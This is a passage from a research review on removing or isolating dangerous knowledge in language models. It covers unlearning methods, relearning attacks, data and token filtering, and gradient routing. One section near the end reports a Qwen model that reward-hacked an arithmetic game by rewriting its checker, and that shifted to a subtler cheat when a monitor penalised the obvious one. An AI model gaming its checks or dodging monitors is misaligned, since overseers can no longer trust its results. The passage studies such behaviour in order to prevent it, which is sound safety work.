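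They treated fine-tuning after unlearning as out of scope, because a company that keeps its weights private can run RMU immediately before deploying the model. A company that publishes its weights cannot control later fine-tuning. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) explains that ordinary unlearning makes dangerous answers unlikely at the current weights but does nothing about the gradient that later training on the subject will produce.

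*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested NPO, another common unlearning method, on Zephyr. Accuracy on the biology questions was 26% after unlearning and rose to 51% after three epochs of relearning. The relearning data came from the material the model was supposed to have forgotten, so some of the gain could be new learning rather than recovered knowledge.

Some methods resist relearning, but they can lower the model's general performance. *SAUL* (2026) compared methods that had all brought WMDP accuracy close to 25%. One built to resist relearning scored 41.4% on MMLU, while the others scored about 54%.

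### Reflection's tests

A developer who finds a dangerous ability in a finished model needs a way to remove it that preserves related skills and still works after further training. Proud and Fram (2026) looked for such a method for the AI company Reflection in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* but did not find one. They used harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, such as capital cities, the directors of invented films and the programming language Perl, in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

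Perl makes a good test because a program either works or doesn't, and because Python and Bash are related skills that the model should keep. Proud and Fram allowed the success rate in each of these two to fall by no more than 10 percentage points. When they applied RMU to all 36 layers of a Qwen model, its Perl worsened slowly for hundreds of steps, then the share of problems it solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373. Such a sharp drop makes it hard to stop at the right moment. In five further runs with a stopping rule, three damaged Bash too much before they reached the target for Perl. Adding Bash to the harmless training text did not help, as all five new runs damaged Bash too much before reaching the Perl target.

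Editing a single layer worked much better at first. All five runs cut the model's Perl performance by more than half and stayed within the limits for other skills. But after training on 8 examples, each model regained at least half of what it had lost. Eight examples teach very little Perl to a model that doesn't know it, so most of the regained ability had probably never been removed.

Facts survived in a different way when Proud and Fram trained two models to refuse geography questions. Both models refused all 159 questions in the test. But when asked whether each of several candidate answers was right, they picked the true one 90.8% of the time if it was on the list, compared with 96.2% for the original model. The candidates came from a much smaller model, whose own most frequent answer was right slightly more often over all 159 questions (85.2% against 83.7%). The experiment shows that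 the refusing models still had the knowledge, but someone who already had the small model would have gained nothing by questioning them this way.

The result for RMU is harder to dismiss. The deepest edits cut the models' accuracy to between 47% and 60% on a test that compared the probabilities they assigned to each possible completion. Yes-or-no questions about the same facts still revealed the right answer every time, in all eight runs. A single test format can therefore make knowledge look lost when it isn't, and WMDP normally uses only one format.

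Proud and Fram found another way a test can mislead. Developers often train a model with more precise numbers than they store in the released copy. Rounding can erase small changes to the weights, so tests should be run on the version people will use. In two early runs, the saved copies showed only about a seventh to a half of the effect on Perl that the same models had shown during training.

They also tried to find the components responsible for a piece of knowledge and edit only those. None of their four methods clearly beat untargeted editing. Edits made with one method resisted relearning well, but so did some edits to randomly chosen features. Another method lowered accuracy on film directors from 90% to 66–70% before it began to harm knowledge of other films.

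A map of a trained model's components can also go out of date when the model is fine-tuned. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits for several tasks while fine-tuning two models. The important attention components changed a great deal, even for a task the model had already mastered, while MLPs changed less. They suspect that targeted unlearning has seemed to work because factual knowledge sits mostly in MLPs. If so, that success would be a poor guide to removing skills, which depend more on attention.

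Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own today". Their evidence comes from small models and harmless subjects. Nobody knows whether a long chain of laboratory or hacking skills would be easier or harder to remove than Perl. They suggest such a chain might be easier to remove if breaking the links between steps is enough.

### Forgetting less and forgetting more

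If shared knowledge makes unlearning reversible, a developer could try to leave that knowledge unchanged during unlearning. In the single-neuron example, this means moving the weights only along (0, 1, 0). The output for the harmless fact then stays the same, so later training on that fact has no error to correct.

Sondej and Yang do this on a larger scale. They find the directions in a model's activity that are common across many texts and remove them from both the activity and the gradients before calculating each weight change. They got the idea from 50 unlearning runs in which they tracked general performance. Relearning reversed what the model had unlearned after its loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but not what it had unlearned before then.

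After 100 epochs of relearning, their method had reduced an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on WMDP questions over 30 times as much as the best older method they tried. This is the most hopeful result for editing a model in place, but it is narrow. The unlearning text consisted of three sentences written from each test question, so it specified exactly which facts to remove. The relearning text covered other facts from the same field. A developer trying to remove a whole field of dangerous knowledge could not list every fact in it.

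In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) make a model forget everything except one chosen subject, so they don't have to list what it should forget. They train the model to make random predictions on text it generated itself, while also training it on medical instructions. Before this training, a small Llama model gave harmful answers to about half of the prompts designed to get round its refusals. Afterwards it gave almost none, and it kept most of its medical ability. But the method also removes harmless abilities outside the chosen subject, so it suits only a model with one well-defined job.

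### Copying the behaviour into a new network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues tested the best result unlearning could achieve. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an identical network on the English alone. The English-only model is the ideal result of unlearning Korean, because it never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to give the same probabilities as the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically.

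When both models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. The same happened with multiplication and division in models that were supposed to know only addition and subtraction. So a model can appear to lack an ability on any test of its answers, in any format, and still hold most of what it needs to recover that ability.

Lee and colleagues had also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to copy the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and they saw that it could make ordinary unlearning last. A developer first uses ordinary unlearning on the original model, which hides the ability without fully removing it, and then distils that model into a new one. This is signal removal for the new network, because it starts without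 the ability and doesn't learn it from the outputs it copies.

With all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU, the new networks always relearned more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some were nearly as slow as networks that had never seen the material. The slowdown was smaller when the unlearning had been poor. After RMU, the arithmetic model still got 6.8% of multiplication and division problems right, compared with 1.3% after the best method, and some of that remaining ability evidently passed to the copy.

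The obvious drawback is that the developer has to train a model from scratch again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets the amount of damage, from 0 (the model is unchanged) to 1 (nothing of it remains). Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage made the removal more durable but required more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the model was as resistant to relearning as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% of the computing needed for that retraining. The developer needed labels for only about 0.01% of the training data, which is an advantage over filtering, but the method is still very expensive.

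Results on WMDP were weaker. With a Gemma model of 2 billion parameters and milder damage, relearning slowed, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the short repair, which used 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. A developer with more computing power might do better, but Lee and colleagues did not test this.

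### Moving knowledge into removable experts

REX, a method published in October 2026, is the best case so far for removing knowledge from a large finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applied it to mixture-of-experts models, the kind that Song and Zheng pruned, in which a router chooses which experts process each token. REX adds new experts, moves the dangerous knowledge into them, and then deletes them.

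In each layer, the developer finds the eight experts that the model uses more for dangerous text than for general text, copies them, and weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text, using a form of gradient routing. Of the experts, dangerous text can change only the copies, and general text can change only the originals. General text also passes through the model as if the copies did not exist. Two penalties train the router to send dangerous text to the copies and keep general text away from them. The dangerous knowledge in the original experts should fade because training no longer rewards it.

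Deleting the new experts removed only some of the dangerous knowledge. On a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%. Some of the knowledge remained in the original experts, and some in attention heads and other parts that the training had not changed. Jin and colleagues therefore applied a light version of RMU to the remaining model, which lowered accuracy to 32.4%. The same RMU treatment alone lowered it to 41.6%, so most of the fall came from RMU, which is known to hide knowledge.

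But the new experts hold a great deal of knowledge. When Jin and colleagues put them back into the cleaned model, its accuracy rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In a second model, deleting the same number of original experts at random hardly changed accuracy. A developer could therefore publish a cleaned model and keep the full one for approved researchers.

REX differs from the others in how it behaves under further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material.

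| Accuracy on WMDP biology questions, Qwen3.5 | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| RMU, the best of nine other methods before fine-tuning | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| REX, new experts present during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, where accuracy rose by only about 10 points. To get this result, the developer has to fine-tune the full model before deleting the experts. During fine-tuning, the router sends any text related to the dangerous subject to those experts, so the resulting weight changes occur in them and are removed when they are deleted. Similarly, in the two-unit network, unit 2 took over only after unit 1 was removed.

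The row above applies to people who download the published model, because they don't have the experts. In that row, accuracy climbed back to 63.0% after fine-tuning, even though the training data contained no biology. This is still far below 78.3%, which suggests that deletion removed something that RMU alone does not. But fine-tuning for ordinary purposes could undo much of the removal, and deliberate training on biology would be a harder test. In Intern-S2, another of the three models tested, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 55.0% even with the experts in place during fine-tuning. The removal of cybersecurity knowledge lasted better, with accuracy staying below 35% in all three models when the experts were in place.

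REX also reduced general knowledge more than RMU did. MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2% on Qwen3.5, while the RMU model in the table stayed at 82.4%. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of the MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop across the three models. Moving knowledge into separate experts did not solve the problem of shared weights, since REX also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

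### Dangers that appear after training

Developers can't always keep dangerous material out of a model from the start, because they don't always know what to exclude. *Pristine Models* (2026), a study of image generators, favours separating unwanted concepts during pretraining, but notes that removal afterwards is still necessary because new restrictions may emerge later. An evaluation may reveal an ability that nobody expected, or a new discovery may make previously harmless knowledge dangerous. Many developers also build on a model that someone else trained, and have no say over its pretraining data. REX and RMU both work on such models.

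How much unlearning achieves depends on who holds the weights. A company that serves its model over the internet can remove dangerous knowledge when it is discovered, and remove it again after every round of fine-tuning, including fine-tuning by customers. Relearning therefore matters less, and the main risk is that the model still reveals the knowledge in response to a different kind of question. A company that has published its weights can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies people already have, and the corrected version has to withstand any further training users give it.

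For dangers that developers can foresee, acting before or during pretraining looks more durable than removing the knowledge afterwards. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) both describe unwanted knowledge as harder to restore by fine-tuning in models trained on filtered data than in models that unlearned it later.

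## Keeping dangerous knowledge out or separable during pretraining

Even if a developer knows before pretraining which knowledge is dangerous, the earlier experiments suggest that removing a component before it stores that knowledge would not keep it out of the model. When Singh and colleagues switched off seven of eight attention heads throughout training, the last head still learned the task. As long as an ability lowers the training loss, gradient descent builds it from whatever parts remain. Masking the training signal for copying, as HAPAX did, worked better than penalising the heads that copy, because rebuilding those heads then did little to lower the loss.

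Data filtering keeps dangerous material out of the training data. Gradient routing instead leaves the material in but lets it change only one part of the network, which the developer later deletes.

The two-unit network shows why routing should help. Suppose its one example is the dangerous knowledge, and that example may update only unit 2. Unit 1 stays at 0.4, unit 2 grows from 0 to 0.6, and the output is correct. Deleting unit 2 returns the output to 0.4, where it was before training. After ordinary training, deleting unit 2 would leave the share that unit 1 had learned. The last column shows how many steps unit 1 needs after the deletion to bring the squared error below 0.01 by itself.

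| Training | Output without unit 2 | Steps to relearn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 5 |
| Example updates only unit 2 | 0.4 | 9 |
| None | 0.4 | 9 |

If this carries over to language models, a dangerous subject should be about as hard to teach to a filtered or routed model as to one never trained on it. The argument has two weak points. Dangerous knowledge may enter the model through text that nobody labelled as dangerous, and a capable model may learn a subject quickly even with no prior knowledge of it.

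### Filtering whole documents

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To keep out the kind of biology that the WMDP benchmark measures, they used a language model to list technical terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and were kept. The rest went to a small classifier, which separated dangerous documents from those merely about biology. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

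The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of a smaller, higher-quality collection used at the end of training. Much of what such filters remove is harmless. According to *Beyond Data Filtering*, the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents at one setting, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

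O'Brien and colleagues had to correct WMDP before they could use it to measure the filter's effect. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, far above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and filtering did not affect their general knowledge.

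The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on biology papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise their scores at all, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text. This fits the argument that unrelated training can reconnect knowledge only if the model still holds it, as partly happened in the published version of REX.

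O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the papers to include errors and mixed these versions into the final stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false papers taught the models enough about the subject to pick up hints in the questions.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers asked filtered models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract. Someone who can find the right passage may not need the model to repeat it, so this weakness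 matters most when the model can do something further with the information. A company that keeps its weights private could even benefit from it, by giving trusted users a filtered model connected to a restricted library.

### The price of ignorance

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is far more than unlearning withstands, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run on the *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might require rarer expertise.

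That obstacle doesn't arise when the material is public. Protein language models learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences and can help biologists predict the effects of mutations. Developers often leave viral proteins out of the training data so that the models are less useful for designing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins.

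Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The effect on viral proteins varied widely between viruses. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while filtering made almost no difference to mutation predictions for the influenza family.

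Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this cost at most about 80 dollars and took less than half a percent of the computing used in pretraining, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

The whole approach is limited because filtering can at best leave a model ignorant of a subject, and a model that has learned everything around that subject may need little computation to learn it. The computation needed to restore the missing knowledge started very low but rose with model size, from under 0.04 exaFLOPs (a measure of total computation) in the two smallest models to between 14 and 24 in the largest.

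### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one paragraph covers the unwanted subject, as when a town's history includes a paragraph about an epidemic. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* tests filtering individual tokens instead, in models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related field.

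The method has two versions, loss masking and removal. Loss masking leaves medical words in the text but ignores the error in predicting them, much as HAPAX did with repeated words. The model still reads the medical words as context for the harmless ones that follow, so it may learn something about them. Removal also ignores the error, but it replaces each medical word with a blank marker so the model can't read it, which leaves gaps in the text.

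The researchers measured the effect by how much training compute an ordinary model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal did only as well on medical text as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. In medium-sized models, filtering tokens also harmed biology knowledge less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

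The token-filtered models still lacked medical knowledge after at least some ordinary post-training. Once trained to answer multiple-choice questions, they scored close to chance on two medical exams. In conversation, they sometimes made fluent but nonsensical claims, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

At 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker fine-tuning on medical papers needed 13 times as many tokens to restore a model trained with token removal as to restore one treated with RMU. The attacker needed only three times as many as for RMU after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A 7,000-fold slowdown in pretraining does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much data, because the attacker trains on concentrated medical text and the model already knows English, chemistry and much of biology.

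The difference between the two versions suggests that reading dangerous words as context teaches a model something useful for relearning. HAPAX used loss masking, so its model may also have been better prepared to learn copying than its low scores suggested.

Filtering could make a model harder to control if the model can no longer recognise a dangerous question. The researchers tested this by training the finished models to refuse medical questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token-filtered models seem to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to refuse medical questions as a whole. They were worse at separating one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily train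 them to refuse questions about infectious disease while still answering questions about neurology.

Labelling every token requires a good classifier. The researchers made training labels with a sparse autoencoder from a larger model, then trained a small network to reproduce them with less compute. Randomly flipping even a small share of that network's labels made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this weakens the model on everything else. Medicine also has an obvious vocabulary, but nobody has shown that a classifier can recognise each sentence that would help someone plan a cyberattack.

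### Suppression on top of filtering

If filtering can only make a model ignorant of a subject, a developer might try to make the model learn that subject more slowly than an ignorant model would. Glarou and Jaggi tried this with DETER, which combines filtering with active suppression. They removed the most medical fifth of the training data and kept the most medical of those documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they applied one step of gradient ascent on these documents, changing the model's weights so that it predicted them worse.

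They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table gives the results at about 1 billion parameters.

| Method | Tokens of medical papers needed |
| --- | --- |
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

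Suppression increased the resources required about twentyfold, compared with threefold in the smallest model. If suppression targeted a component, the model would probably learn to work around it, as happened in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's work. Here suppression acts on the model's predictions, so it counteracts improvement in medical predictions regardless of which components produce it.

Two million tokens, however, is only about 0.01% of the text the model saw in pretraining. It is also far below the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies used different endpoints. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge with questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which it may improve at partly by learning their style. When the attack continued well past this point, the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the document-filtered one, but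 by the end it had lost its advantage over the token-filtered one.

Glarou and Jaggi also varied when suppression began. With the same number of suppression steps, starting 60% of the way through pretraining made medicine harder to relearn than starting immediately. In a model with 521 million parameters, starting immediately kept about 85% of this resistance to relearning and did less harm to general knowledge and biology. They suggest that a network early in training does not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so suppressing medicine damages what the subjects share. Larger models may separate subjects sooner. If so, the best time to suppress an ability depends on how developed the network is, just as the effect of a brain lesion depends on the maturity of the surrounding tissue.

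### Confining what the data can change

With gradient routing, the model learns from all the data, including dangerous text, but the developer controls which parts of the network each kind of data updates. *Beyond Data Filtering* uses a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the dangerous subject. Training then follows three rules.

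| Text | Parts that process it | Parts it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled dangerous | All | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled harmless | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For dangerous text, the program calculates the gradient for every weight, then sets it to zero outside the reserved part. An earlier version of gradient routing, from 2024, blocked the gradient as it travelled back through the network, which also disturbed the learning of other weights. For harmless text, the program switches off the reserved part during the calculation. This trains the rest of the network to work without it, as in dropout, except that the same part is always missing. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

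The researchers tried this on a 254-million-parameter model trained on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They used automatic topic labels to identify the biology articles, which made up about 3.7% of the text. They treated 10% of the remaining text as labelled harmless and the other 90% as unlabelled.

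For comparison, the researchers trained one model without the biology articles and a second one without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. At any given level of general knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either of these. It also kept more knowledge of the related subjects than the second one did.

Then they fine-tuned the models on an equal mix of biology and other text until each predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model.

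| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
| --- | --- |
| RMU after ordinary training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| SGTM | 92 million |

These results match the prediction closely. The full pretraining data included roughly 137 million tokens of biology. To catch up, the SGTM model needed about two thirds of that amount, and the model treated with RMU needed about a tenth. Deleting the reserved part seems to have removed most of what the SGTM model had learned about biology.

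Some of the resistance to relearning may arise because SGTM slowed general learning by about 6%, and a weaker model may learn anything more slowly. When the researchers compared SGTM with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general knowledge, the two relearning curves converged in the later stages. SGTM is therefore probably about as durable as good filtering.

### Examples that nobody labelled

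The main advantage of gradient routing over filtering is that it handles labeling mistakes better. If a filter misses a dangerous document, the document stays in the training data and can change any weight. Under SGTM, a missed document can also change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved part, a tendency researchers call absorption.

The version of the two-unit network with two weights in a row shows how it could arise. Suppose labelled examples have already raised unit 2's weights to 0.5, while unit 1's weights are still at 0.1. The next example is unlabelled and is allowed to update both units. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight in its unit, so unit 2's weights move five times as far. Because a unit's contribution is the product of its weights, the step adds about 25 times as much to unit 2's contribution as to unit 1's. The same competition limited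 learning in the slower pathway of Kleinman and colleagues' networks, but here it keeps dangerous knowledge out of the part of the network that will be kept.

To measure absorption in language models, the researchers trained them on simple stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

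They checked the explanation by turning off all the masks and looking at the gradients. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the reserved part than English text did. But both languages produced updates of fairly similar size in the other weights, which is surprising if those weights learn hardly any Spanish. The researchers think the direction of the updates may matter as well as their size. The evidence for absorption is therefore strong, but the explanation has only been partly tested. The test was also easy in one respect, because two languages share much less than virology and ordinary biology do.

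### Several removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended gradient routing to several subjects at once and to larger models. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP, called a module, to each layer for every restricted subject. Virology text, for example, passes through both the main network and the virology module. It always updates the module, but it updates the main network only some of the time, in about half of the batches in the main experiment. Never updating the main network on restricted text would separate the subjects better, but the model would learn them less well. Ordinary text updates the main network, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on so that the main network learns to work with it.

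The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of ordinary text and 160 million tokens from four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each subject with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's loss / training the ordinary model needs to reach its own final loss

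The ordinary model is trained on all the data. If it trains for 10,000 steps, and the tested model predicts virology only as well as the ordinary model did at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.60. A developer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects the model should keep and as low as possible for the rest. A ratio of zero isn't achievable in practice, because learning English helps a model predict any English text.

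When every text had a correct label, GRAM did about as well as filtering at both keeping and removing subjects. The researchers then discarded half the labels. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as ordinary, and its ratio for removed subjects was 0.85. GRAM let unlabelled text update the main network and all the modules, and its ratio was 0.60. Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to absorption, but they have not tested this directly.

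A simpler method than GRAM trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small set of added weights for each restricted subject. It matched GRAM when the labels were complete, but did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing. It also got worse at individual subjects when several sets of added weights were active at once, whereas GRAM's modules combined without loss.

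Removable modules also reduce a serious drawback of filtering, the loss of legitimate uses. A vaccine researcher needs much of the virology that a developer would filter out. With GRAM, an approved laboratory could use the model with its virology module while everyone else uses it without that module. Four modules give 16 possible combinations from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate model for each. This restriction works only while the developer controls the modules, because anyone can attach them once they are public.

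Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison with complete labels in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, with both GRAM and filtering. They suggest that small models improve on virology mostly by learning general English, which filtering doesn't remove, while large models learn more that is specific to virology. They did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. The attack used only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning at every size, so it is weak evidence of what a determined attacker with a large collection of papers could do.

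### Image generators

The same idea works in models that generate images. *Deep Ignorance* and SGTM treat a whole document as dangerous or harmless, but a picture of a gun on a beach also contains harmless details such as sand, shadows and reflections. *Pristine Models* describes image generators that split each caption in two. "A dark object resting on sand" goes to a shared branch of the network, and "an assault rifle" goes to a branch that the developer later detaches.

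When prompted for restricted content, an image generator trained on a full collection of 12 million images produced it in 29.1% of tests. A generator trained only on the safe images did so in 0.1%, but it followed ordinary prompts less well. The generator with a detachable branch did so in 1.6% and recovered more than half of that loss in quality.

The researchers also compared separating the knowledge from the start with separating it afterwards. They took a generator trained in the ordinary way, added the same branches and retrained it on all the original data. Both generators avoided the forbidden objects when asked for them by name. By other measures, the retrofitted generator's images still resembled the forbidden classes more closely, perhaps because the new branches had to fit a network that had already mixed the two kinds of knowledge. This is one of the few direct tests of the same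 separation at two different times, and the results favour separating from the start. However, the test used images, and the attacks on the finished generator used misleading prompts.

### Sealing a finished model

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* describes gradient sealing, which tries to protect a model after pretraining but before publication. The method relies on the fact that when the input to a common MLP neuron is far enough below zero, small changes to the input hardly affect the output, so almost no gradient passes through the neuron. The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on samples of the forbidden subject and notes which neurons' inputs rise. The developer then returns to the original weights and trains the model to keep those inputs far below zero on forbidden text while preserving its normal behaviour.

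Sealed models resisted learning the forbidden subject better than models treated with ordinary unlearning. But a preliminary experiment shows that a network can still compensate substantially. The researchers taught a 2-billion-parameter model facts about invented authors while blocking all learning through the 10% of neurons that seemed most important for learning them. The model still learned about three quarters as much as usual, because most of the network could still learn from the training signal. Someone who holds the weights might also be able to shift the sealed inputs back up directly.

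### Routing bad behaviour during reinforcement learning

Gradient routing can also deal with unwanted behaviour that appears after pretraining. During reinforcement learning, some models learn to reward hack, or exploit a flaw in how training scores their attempts. A developer can use a monitor to catch attempts that do this and lower their score, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

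Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, instead used the monitor to decide which neurons each attempt could update. They added two sets of neurons to a model. Flagged attempts keep their full score but update only the second set, which the developer deletes after training. Other attempts update both sets. The model also practises on separate tasks where cheating is impossible, with only the first set switched on.

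They tried this on an arithmetic game in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had to submit both a solution and the program that checks it. The monitor could recognise only one way of cheating, which was to replace the checking program with one that accepts anything. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, the model switched to removing one of the game's rules from the checking program, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, deleting the second set of neurons reduced every kind of cheating almost to zero. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before in a version of the game that did not allow cheating.

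This is a small example of the argument from compensation. The penalty blocked one way of cheating, but the scoring still rewarded cheating, so the model found another. Routing let the model learn the cheat it had already found, but in neurons the researchers could delete. When the monitor was not used to route updates, deleting the second set of neurons left the model cheating in about 22% of attempts, so the extra neurons alone do not explain the result. The game is simple, and the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on data that made it cheat occasionally. It is unknown whether a monitor that misses most kinds of cheating would be enough in realistic work.

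### Shared skills and unlisted dangers

Filtering and routing both require a boundary between what to remove and what to keep, and some skills do not have one. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible in such cases, whatever the method. Even medicine and biology were hard to separate, as every method that Glarou and Jaggi tested, including plain filtering, made their models worse at biology questions.

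Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for preventing unwanted behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on data filtered to remove toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering can remove precise facts because these come from a small number of documents, whereas rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no particular knowledge and can emerge from almost any text.

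The models tested so far also differ greatly from the ones developers release. The largest language model these researchers pretrained from scratch has 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version passed 50% on WMDP. Larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that slip through a filter, which would reverse the encouraging trend with model size. Roland and colleagues do not know whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning would strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules. A model that reasons at length may also work out facts it never learned in training.

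Developers who use SGTM or GRAM must know before training starts which text to route, just as those who filter training data must know what to look for. If they discover a danger later, they must either train a new model or fall back on a method such as REX.
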